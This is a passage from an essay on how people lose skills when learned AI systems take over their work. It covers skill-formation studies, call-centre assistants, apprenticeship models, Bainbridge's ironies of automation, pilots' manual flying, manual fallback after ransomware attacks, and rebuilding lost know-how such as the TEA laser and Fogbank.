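Other experiments give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's work while they had it but made them perform worse once it was taken away, mainly if they had asked for solutions rather than hints. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of that gain remained a week later. The gains were largest among people who asked for explanations of concepts. People who had the assistant write text for them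 did not keep their gains after losing access to it.

Some evidence from medicine is also encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors who trained with an AI detector went on to perform better colonoscopies. However, they reviewed past records from only six doctors, and the less experienced doctors in Norway showed no lasting benefit.

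### Customer-support agents who learned from the best

The main evidence that a model can pass captured know-how back to people comes from call-centre work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents who answered customers' technical questions by text chat. Their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, giving particular weight to what the best performers did.

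Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained about twice as much. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

The economists found that during outages of the assistant, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. These agents had therefore learned some of their best colleagues' know-how from the model, rather than just copying its answers.

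The programmers who handed over their tasks had less chance to learn than the support agents did. They saw a finished program once, whereas an agent saw hundreds of suggested replies to real customers and how each customer reacted. This is fairly close to sitting beside an expert. It is also similar to how the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, though the agents lacked the grandmasters' decades of experience.

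The outages were brief, so they don't show how much an agent would remember after months without the assistant. Handling a chat quickly is also only part of the job. An agent may remember a good way to calm an angry customer or the usual fix for a login problem and still not know what to do about a fault that the best agents never encountered.

### When a trade stops training people

A newcomer can learn from an assistant like this only if somebody hires her. Apprentices have traditionally done routine work for low pay in exchange for the chance to learn by watching and helping an expert. If a machine does the routine work, the expert has less reason to take on a beginner.

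Matt Beane, who studies how people work with new technology, saw something similar in surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years observing operations at five sites and interviewed people about training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way and gradually takes on harder steps. A surgical robot lets the senior surgeon control the instruments alone from a console, so trainees spent much of their time watching.

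Only a minority of the trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so by going against the usual rules. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated with less supervision than they were supposed to have. This left the other trainees with fewer opportunities. The case shows that training can fail even when a hospital still employs trainees and wants them to learn. It is not an example of capture, because the robots were not trained on surgeons' know-how.

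*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents an economic model of a similar problem. Everyone in the model starts as a novice, works for one expert, and then becomes an expert with exactly the same skill. Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts, and each expert's project needs five novices. There are enough novices for 20 projects, which the 20 best experts run, so every novice learns from one of the best. If a machine then takes over a fifth of the novices' work, each project needs only four novices, so there are enough for 25 projects.

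Total output rises and all 100 novices still have jobs. But 20 of them now learn from five experts who were not previously good enough to run a project. These novices become weaker experts than they would have been, and later teach their own novices less.

The size of the effect depends on how much better the best experts are than the rest. If skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of everyone else, each generation's skill is

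*n*^(1/α)

times that of the one before, where *n* is the number of novices per expert and a smaller α means that the best are further ahead. With α = 4, skill grows by 50 per cent per generation when *n* is 5 and by 41 per cent when *n* is 4. Over a generation of 30 years, that is the difference between growth of about 1.35 and 1.16 per cent a year.

In a 2025 version of his paper, Ide estimated that automating entry-level work could reduce annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on how much work AI takes over. At the top of that range, output per person after 30 years would be about a tenth lower than without the automation. These are rough calculations from a simple model, and real novices also learn from colleagues, books and their own mistakes.

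AI could have the opposite effect if it saved experts enough supervision time to run more projects. If the best experts could each run three of the smaller projects in the time they used to need for two, they would train six novices for every five they trained before. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, possibly because AI had not yet saved experts much time. Newer models may save them more.

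In principle, novices could pay the best experts to keep training them, but few have the money, and it is hard to borrow because a bank can't repossess a skill. Zhang (2026), in *The Broken Job Ladder*, examines what happens when novices also can't afford to work for very little. Suppose a law firm pays a junior $50,000 for routine work that a machine can now do for $5,000. Employing her would cost the firm an extra $45,000, and it would gain only a better-trained lawyer. She might accept $5,000 in return for a much better-paid career later, but she can't live on it. If she needs $40,000, the firm has to contribute $35,000 towards her training.

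Suppose a junior lawyer, once trained, is worth $60,000 to the firm if she stays, but competitors hire away half of those it trains. The firm can expect to gain only $30,000, so it buys the AI's work instead of hiring her. Society loses a lawyer whose training would have been worth the cost. Managers who expect to leave before she is fully trained will value her training even less. Before AI, the firm did not face this choice because it needed juniors to do routine work.

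Some training continues in Zhang's model, because experienced lawyers become scarcer and more valuable until some firms find it worthwhile to train new ones again. Zhang suggests lending money to trainees, or creating university residencies in which graduates do supervised routine work for firms. The graduates would pay tuition, which they could cover with student loans, and the firms would pay for the work.

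These models show how training could decline, but they don't establish that it has. Ide cites several studies in which employment of junior workers had weakened relative to that of senior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But employment figures are a poor measure of training. In the example with 100 novices, learning gets worse even though nobody loses a job, and a firm that hires fewer juniors might train the remaining ones better. Where young people work seems to affect how much they learn. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues in which younger engineers who shared an office with experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. To tell whether training has declined, researchers would need to find out who today's juniors are learning from, and so far there are only anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at smaller firms.

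### Which lost skills are worth keeping?

People have stopped practising many skills without regretting it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade used to worry that younger surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they don't need to, because the technology has improved enough to deal with many of those complications. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably accept doctors who find fewer adenomas without AI, provided the AI is always available and they find more with it than they ever did before.

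Chehade's reply depends on the new method covering the cases that used to require the old one. Until it did, some patients still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen. The reply fails if someone has to take over at once when a model stops working or meets a situation it can't handle, as an airline pilot may have to. It also fails if people need the skill to tell whether the model is right. Someone who can't find an error in a timer isn't qualified to approve an AI's version, even if programmers never have to write one by hand again.

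A skill may also matter because it leads to another. A lawyer who has never reviewed routine contracts may lack the judgement to negotiate a difficult one, even if nobody would miss the reviewing itself. Chehade's younger surgeons avoided this problem because they were still learning to operate, though with different instruments.

The consequences of being wrong also depend on the kind of loss. A rusty doctor can practise again, and a programmer who learned little from using an AI assistant can take a course, but a trade that has trained no one for a generation may have no teachers left.

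## Can people take over when the learned system fails?

Manual fallback is people's ability to run an operation without the learned system, and they can lose it while the system is working well. Unlike a doctor who is out of practice, an operator whose controller has just failed may have only minutes to take over, and the plant may already be in trouble.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the job, and automation removes the everyday work that used to prepare operators for it.

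An experienced operator brings a process to a new temperature with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. Bainbridge thought that an operator who had only watched the process for years might become a novice again. If the temperature then swung, the operator would not know whether the plant or the last adjustment was at fault. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. There was already concern in 1983 that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

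Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

Having people watch the controller does not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens, and they can copy numbers into a log without noticing what the numbers are. The controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heater gradually clogs, the controller keeps opening the steam valve further, so the temperature stays on target until the valve is fully open.

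Bainbridge argued that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must decide in a way they can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. This requirement is a serious problem for learned controllers, because nobody can tell from the weights why the controller moved a valve. Her final irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

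### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of experience, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows a pilot which way to move the controls) turned off.

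Casner and colleagues judged the pilots' hand-flying skills rusty but largely intact, which is more encouraging than Bainbridge's prediction. On the way down towards the airport, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15 per cent of cases without either aid, compared with 8 per cent on autopilot, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Navigation without the flight computer went much worse. All but one pilot could still tune the radio beacons, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misidentified the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

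The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that identify instrument failures. When the airspeed readings became false, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

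The study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how well they navigated earlier in their careers. The airport was unfamiliar to most of them, and the copilot had instructions not to help. But a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues found a similar split after pilots had gone four months without flying. A column operator's skill is probably more at risk than a pilot's, because setting a valve takes little dexterity and most of the skill lies in working out what is happening.

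At the time of the study, as now, American rules let pilots go almost two years without flying if they carried no passengers and flew by sight, but only six months if they flew on instruments. Airline pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days, which mainly exercises the skills that fade most slowly. Since March 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand at low speed, to arrive and depart on instruments, and to handle unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that 15 of the 16 pilots had trouble with.

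### The accountants who did not know what was missing

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants, unlike pilots, did not expect that they might one day have to do their work by hand. Part of their job was to track the falling value of clients' buildings, vehicles and machines, which companies may write off at one rate in their accounts and another for tax. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts and €25,000 for tax, someone has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward, sometimes for years.

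In 2008 the firm bought a program that did this and produced finished tax reports. The reports were reliably correct, and the tax office had fewer questions than before. The accountants gradually stopped checking the figures, rarely opened the feature that explained them, and paid little attention in training sessions, since the program would apply any new rule. Managers made one employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and did not test the others. Because nothing went wrong, nobody noticed that the accountants were losing their skills.

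In 2015 the managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The employee who knew the rules best left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between the two sets of write-offs. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the case, reports that the accountants had not known the old program allocated these differences, so they could not ask for the new one to do it.

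The firm had to hire consultants from the program's vendor to trace the errors. The accountants studied tax law and the old program's manual, worked out the program's logic from its forms and past client records, and wrote manuals of their own. Managers made outside training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The evidence is mostly the recollections of four employees. Two of them had joined at about the time the program arrived and had never fully learned the manual work. The firm was also lucky that tax reports can wait for a correction and that the old program followed rules people could reconstruct. A trained model would have left them examples of its answers but no rules to recover.

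### Norsk Hydro calls on its pensioners

On 19 March 2019, hackers locked the files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay a ransom. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a spokesman says most of the company had to work for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown away its computers and phones.

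The attack did not directly hit the machines that make aluminium, but many factories lost their order books and customer lists. The division that shapes aluminium into parts for builders and carmakers was the worst affected. Its output fell by 50 per cent, according to BreachExchange's *Norsk Hydro's production near normal after cyber attack*. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) reported that output was back to 70 to 80 per cent a week after the attack, except in one unit that was almost at a standstill. By 12 April the division was at 85 to 90 per cent. The attack eventually cost the company more than 800 million kroner.

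When ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, some machines had been automatic for so long that nobody on the staff had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back and offered to help. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware*, says they knew the old paper system, while the company's spokesman mentions their skill with the machinery. The spokesman thinks newspaper headlines about pensioners saving Hydro were exaggerated, and the company has not published figures on how much the retirees contributed. Hydro concluded that it had removed too many buttons and that it made sense to restore some manual controls.

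A Belgian plant carried on almost normally because its sales manager distrusted the computer system and printed all the orders every Monday. The staff there needed information more than a lost skill. Relying on retired staff is a poor plan for the future, because a company that has run a machine automatically for 40 years will have no retirees who remember running it by hand.

### Asahi and the Romanian hospitals

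The Japanese brewer Asahi had a similar experience after a cyberattack on 29 September 2025. Production had to stop because of the company-wide failure, although the attack did not directly affect output at Asahi's 30 domestic factories, LexisNexis reports. Six beer factories restarted within about a week, while staff took orders and arranged shipments by hand. System-based ordering resumed in December, and logistics returned to normal in February 2026, according to The Drinks Business (2026).

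Manual work let Asahi keep supplying beer, but less than before. Jiji Press' *Asahi's Beer, Quasi-Beer Sales Fall 11 Pct in Jan* (2026) reports that sales fell 19 per cent in November, 16 per cent in December and 11 per cent in January from a year earlier. Asahi attributed part of November's fall to customers who had rushed to order in October. Soft drinks did worse at first, with October revenue at about 60 per cent of the previous year's.

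More than 100 Romanian hospitals went offline in February 2024 to stop an attack that was spreading through their medical software. Doctors registered patients offline and asked laboratories for results on paper. In *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper* (Tidy, 2026), some of them said this was easier because Romania had gone digital fairly recently. Their explanation fits Bainbridge's concern about later generations, but it is only their impression.

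All three cases were attacks on ordinary computer systems, but AI services also have outages. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the research company Ookla counted 51 days of major disruption across four AI assistants in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Ookla counted each service separately and included a day if complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median for the whole period, so part of the increase may reflect more users.

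### How much practice is enough?

Operators who adjust a distillation column every 15 minutes make 96 adjustments a day, or about 35,000 a year. If an AI controller takes over and the operators practice only in four four-hour drills a year, they make 64 adjustments a year at the same rate, or about one for every 550 they used to make.

The comparison is slightly unfair because several people share the post. If there are five, each used to make about 7,000 adjustments a year. If each now does all four drills alone at the controls, each makes 64, a little under 1 per cent of that. If they take turns during each drill, each makes about 13.

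Drills can also concentrate on difficult cases. If only one adjustment in 500 was difficult, each operator faced about 14 difficult ones a year, and a drill programme made up entirely of difficult cases would provide more than four times as many. So 64 adjustments could be good preparation for known faults, but they are unlikely to preserve a feel for how the column normally behaves.

Bainbridge suggested preserving that feel with a short period of hands-on control in every shift. One hour in each eight-hour shift would give the five operators about 4,400 adjustments a year between them. But if the AI uses 40 per cent less steam than people do, as ENEOS Materials reported for its butadiene column, that hour would raise steam use by about 8 per cent. A plant could reduce the added cost by choosing hours when steam is cheap.

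### What a working fallback needs

A fallback needs enough trained people on every shift, including nights and holidays. They need instruments they can read and valves they can move without the model. Bainbridge recommended wiring the main readings directly to the display, so that operators would not depend on the computer for them.

They also need written procedures, on paper or on a separate system, so that a tired operator can look up which readings to check first. Procedures can't cover every fault, and Bainbridge pointed out the irony of training people to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence.

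A slower safe mode gives people time to think. On the column, this might mean cutting the feed by half and running well inside the temperature limits, which wastes steam but makes mistakes less serious. The system could switch to this mode before handing over control. The operator should also see what the controller has been doing, such as how far it has opened the steam valve over the past hour, because this may reveal a fault that the controller was compensating for.

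The plant can test whether all this works by switching the model off on an ordinary day, with an experienced supervisor ready to step in. The test should include the least experienced crew, and managers should record how long the crew takes to steady the column and how much product it spoils. Some tests should leave the model running but feed it a false reading in a simulator, because errors can be harder to notice than an outage. The accountants' errors went unnoticed for months.

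Four drills for five operators take 80 hours of staff time a year, which is cheap. Extra staff, duplicate instruments and a realistic simulator cost far more, though a plant that trained its controller on a simulator may be able to train people on it too. A rough limit on what the whole fallback is worth per year is

chance of a failure in a year × (loss without the fallback − loss with it).

If a plant expects one long failure every ten years, and each would cost €5 million without a fallback or €1 million with one, it should spend up to €400,000 a year on the fallback (0.1 × €4 million). This calculation leaves out injuries, which may justify spending much more, and the chance of failure is often a guess.

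### When it is better to stop

Some operations don't need people who can take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. If an unpractised crew could flood a column or overheat a reactor, the plant should shut down, even though production is lost. Hanna and Muldowney's *Why is Everything Breaking?* recounts how American aviation authorities grounded all flights for several hours in November 2026, after a failure they eventually blamed on a new fibre optic cable. This stranded passengers but was safe for aircraft on the ground. Someone or something still has to be able to land an aircraft that is already in the air.

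Other failures happen too fast for people to take over. Bainbridge gave the example of a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, where some failures develop within seconds. She argued that these need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

A second automatic system may also be better than an operator who is out of practice, provided it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose the main controller and the backup each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. But if a tenth of the main controller's failures also disable the backup, both fail on about one day in 900. Two models trained on the same log could easily fail in the same situations. A simple PID controller that holds the column steady at half its normal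 feed would be a more independent backup, and engineers can check its settings.

Even then, the plant needs people who can repair and restart it. Start-up is often the hardest part of the job, so a safe shutdown only postpones the problem if no one can restart the plant.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can override them and bring them to a safe stop. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for these uses.

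Stopping a system takes much less skill than doing its job. The ENEOS operators who phoned to ask whether they could switch off the AI still knew how to run the column, but their successors may not. A power company could probably comply with the Act with a stop button and a well-trained supervisor, even if nobody on the shift could balance the network by hand. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but doesn't require that people be part of them.

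Some sector rules are more demanding. Norway requires hydropower companies to keep their control systems separate from their office networks, which is why Norsk Hydro's power stations were unaffected by the 2019 attack. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to test their continuity plans for important computer systems at least once a year, though they can meet much of this requirement with a second computer system.

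To keep a licence active, an American nuclear operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and pass an operating test every year. The shift requirement has the same weakness as the pilots' flying hours, since an operator can spend a quiet shift watching automatic systems. The test is harder to pass without the skill, because operators have to show that they can respond to faults.

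## Can a system be corrected and rebuilt if its know-how exists only in a model?

A crew that can run the column by hand gives the plant time, but someone still has to find and fix the fault in the controller, or build a new controller if the old one is gone for good. Both jobs draw on the know-how that the model replaced.

### Four steps to a correction

Suppose the controller starts opening the steam valve too far on wet days. To correct this, someone must notice the error, find its cause, know how far the valve should have opened, and change the system.

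An error is easy to notice if it shows up in a measurement, as impure product does. Otherwise, someone must be able to look at a decision and see that it is odd. The accountants who had stopped checking their tax program could not do this, so they learned of their errors from clients and the tax office.

The error could come from the model, a wet sensor or a change in the supply of waste heat. Engineers can give the model made-up readings and see which ones change its output, but there are a great many combinations to try. An operator who remembers that one thermometer reads low in the rain could save them weeks. Interpretability research may eventually shorten the search too.

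Measurements often don't show the right action. The temperature and the steam bill may show that a valve movement was bad, but not what would have been better. For a contract or a research document, there is often nothing to measure, and the right answer is whatever skilled people would accept.

Engineers can change the system by retraining the model on corrected examples or by putting a fixed limit on its output, such as never opening the valve beyond 60 per cent. Someone who knows the column has to supply the examples or choose the limit, then check that the controller has not got worse on dry days. If the plant rents the model, the vendor may be the only one able to retrain it.

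### What a weaker reviewer costs

Because nobody can read a model's rules, an organisation may have people check a random sample of its decisions. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong and *d* the share of errors that a reviewer recognises. The chance of catching at least one error in *n* reviews is

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who spots 90 per cent of errors must check about 165 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error. A reviewer who spots only 30 per cent must check about 498.

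The formula leaves out false alarms, which also triple when a weaker reviewer makes up for less skill by doing three times as many reviews. Suppose that both reviewers also object to 5 per cent of correct decisions. The skilled reviewer would flag about 3 real errors and 8 false alarms, and the weaker one about 3 real errors and 24 false alarms. Someone would then have to separate the real errors from the false alarms, which takes the skill that the weaker reviewer lacks.

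Real errors also tend to cluster. If they all happen in heavy rain, and heavy rain accounts for 4 per cent of decisions, then half the decisions made in heavy rain are wrong. A skilled reviewer who suspects that rain is the problem and checks only those decisions needs about five reviews instead of 165. But a reviewer who learned the job by watching the model may think its wet-weather settings are normal, in which case *d* is zero and the reviewer won't recognize the errors however many decisions they check.

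### When the log records only the model

Once a model runs the column, new logs record what the model did, which matters most when conditions change. Suppose the plant fits a larger valve, so the one-weight model that opened the valve 1.5 points per degree of cold should now open it 1 point per degree. An operator would notice the column overheating and open the valve less, and the log would record the change. The model still opens the valve 3 points for 2 degrees of cold, and the log records 3. If engineers retrain the model on that log, its prediction already matches the record, so the slope is 2 × (3 − 3) × 2 = 0 and the weight stays at 1.5.

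A log that includes the overheating is more useful, because offline reinforcement learning can take results into account. But if the model always makes the same movement in the same situation, the log contains no alternatives to compare it with. To get them, engineers would have to vary the settings on purpose and accept some spoiled product.

Language models have a related problem because their outputs vary, and rare ones can be lost when one model is trained on another's answers. Suppose a model learned from a veteran to use an unusual remedy in one case out of 100. If engineers train a second model on 100 of its answers, there is a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none contains the remedy. The second model would then have no example of it to learn from, and neither would a third model trained on the second's answers. A larger dataset would be more likely to include this remedy but could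 still miss much rarer ones.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of models trained on other models' output. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues found that when they trained successive models on AI-generated text, the rarer kinds of output deteriorated and the overall range narrowed. In a 2026 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, one model picked up another's bias solely from sequences of numbers that the other had produced, although the bias was not visible in any single output. Engineers who remove the obvious mistakes from an old model's log before retraining could therefore still pass on its biases.

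Keeping the original human records in every new training set should stop rare remedies from vanishing, but those records don't show what a skilled person would do with the new valve. Training on a model's own output can also work very well if something independent checks the results. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determined who had won. Good instruments on a column provide a partial check, but a system that judges documents needs people to keep judging documents too.

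### Copying a laser from the literature

Rebuilding a system from records is an old problem in science and engineering. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

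Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published about it. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

Even the laboratories with working lasers did not know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised, only because of his previous experience, that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. Other details mattered less than people assumed. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A second laboratory found such electrodes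 impossible to make. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

Some of the missing knowledge was merely secret. Rival scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors had to know what to ask. Franker papers would have helped. One later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, though an American laboratory that set out to follow it still began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. Collins accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without help. The laboratories learned from papers that the laser was possible and roughly how it worked, but they needed a practitioner to tell them which of its many details to worry about.

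### Could the world forget how to make nuclear weapons?

In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie presents an argument he developed with Graham Spinardi that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". Knowledge in widely copied documents will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but tacit knowledge can die out if nobody practises it and passes it on. After a gap of perhaps two generations, engineers who had all the documents would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

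Part of the evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the original task. They had the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because it had also taken on purifying plutonium. Much of their work was on practical problems that had looked simple beforehand.

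Later atomic bomb programmes were still slow, even with far better information. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recount that the Soviet Union received a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945 and set out to copy it. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original American project. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. These comparisons are imperfect, since the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

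MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, the closest thing in this history to a learned system, but they insisted that the programs did not replace judgement. They considered a prediction of a bomb's power "pretty good" if it was within 25 per cent of the measured result, and they used each test explosion to adjust the programs. When the United States stopped underground testing in 1992, the designers lost their source of fresh evidence, much as a plant does when its log records only the model. There were a few dozen fully experienced designers, and their number was shrinking.

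MacKenzie concedes that rebuilders would have some advantages. They would know the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. They could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and there might be simpler routes to a crude bomb. The argument is therefore stronger about losing a particular sophisticated design than about losing the ability to make any bomb. Supporters of disarmament might welcome either loss. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

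### The impurity in Fogbank

The United States did lose part of this know-how by accident. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided to make it again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

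The agency's staff reconstructed the process from historical records and built a new plant. In March 2007 they found problems with the final batches, and a crash programme failed to fix them in time. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing a Los Alamos laboratory journal, reports that the new process made a purer material than the old one. The warhead needed the old impurity to work as intended, so the staff had to revise the process to put it back. The records were evidently detailed enough for the new staff to make something very like Fogbank, but did not show that the impurity mattered.

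The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the production problems cost $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving them, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

GAO blamed poor management as well as lost know-how. The new plant opened about a year late, which left staff only half the planned time to relearn the process. The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but admitted that retirements had made the job harder. The agency had also been overconfident. In 2000 it dropped the idea of a substitute because it had made Fogbank before, even though a review of an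 earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

### Losing the weights, the data or the vendor

A learned controller can depend on an unnoticed flaw, as Fogbank production depended on an impurity. Suppose the plant's old logging software rounded temperatures to the nearest degree, and the model relied on that rounding to filter out small fluctuations. If engineers install software that reports tenths of a degree, the controller may start reacting to every small fluctuation. It would perform worse with more precise data, and the engineers could not find the reason by inspecting its weights.

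If a plant loses a model's weights but keeps the training data, it can train another model, provided it still has someone who knows how. The people with that know-how can leave too. Bridgewater's team gained about 11 percentage points of accuracy by refining a standard training recipe, so a successor who had the data but not the refined recipe might lose most of that gain.

A plant that loses the training data but keeps the model's weights can run the controller as long as the column stays the same. When the column changes, engineers can use the old model's answers, which carry over its faults, as training examples, or collect new examples from people who can still do the job.

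If a vendor closes or withdraws a product, the customer can lose both the weights and the data, and may have only a log of the model's inputs and outputs. A vendor may also replace a model with a newer one that is better on average but worse for this column.

Lost hardware is usually the easiest loss to repair, because engineers can generally adapt a model to run on different chips. Replacing instruments may be harder. If a new thermometer sits higher up the column and reads 2 degrees lower than the old one, an exact copy of the model will control the column badly until somebody corrects the reading.

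### What to keep

Storing a model's weights costs little, but to use them later the plant also needs the software that runs them and a record of how it prepares each reading for the model. A plant that rents its model could ask for a contract that requires a third party to hold a copy and release it to the plant if the vendor closes.

Training data are much more useful with their context, such as which valve was in place, which instructions applied, and whether a person or a model made each decision. The archive should also include failed runs. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. The model was then better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

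A future team could check whether its rebuilt controller is good enough by running it on test cases whose answers practitioners have agreed on. The same cases would show whether a vendor's update had made the controller worse. A readable summary should explain the purpose of each limit and list the known faults. Interviews with experts are a good source for this summary if the plant holds them before the experts leave.

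Only people who still do the work can supply correct answers for conditions that nobody has recorded. Drills help them stay ready to take over, and the short period of hands-on control that Bainbridge suggested for every shift would also add new human decisions to the log. Reviewers should write down what they would do before they see the model's suggestion, so that the record shows their own judgement.

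Keeping people in practice is by far the most expensive of these measures, and not every process needs it. A plant that could buy an equivalent controller from several vendors within a week may need only good files. The laser and Fogbank cases suggest that files are not enough when the process is unusual and few people have ever run it.

### The case that rebuilding will get easier

The history of lasers and warheads may be a poor guide to learned systems. Collins concluded that nobody could separate the knowledge of how to build the laser from the person who carried it, but an organisation can copy a trained model along with its know-how. If laser laboratories could have copied a skilled builder in the same way, none of them would have had to visit Canada. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to develop and can't be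 copied directly, whereas a company can replicate an AI system for the cost of the computing. Know-how stored in a model's weights also isn't lost through retirement or lack of practice.

AI may also be able to rediscover lost methods. Yokogawa's controller found a way to run the butadiene column without learning from the operators' choices. By 2007, computer models had also improved enough to give the laboratory more confidence in a substitute for Fogbank. People can also learn from a model, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero, so they may be able to regain a skill they have lost.

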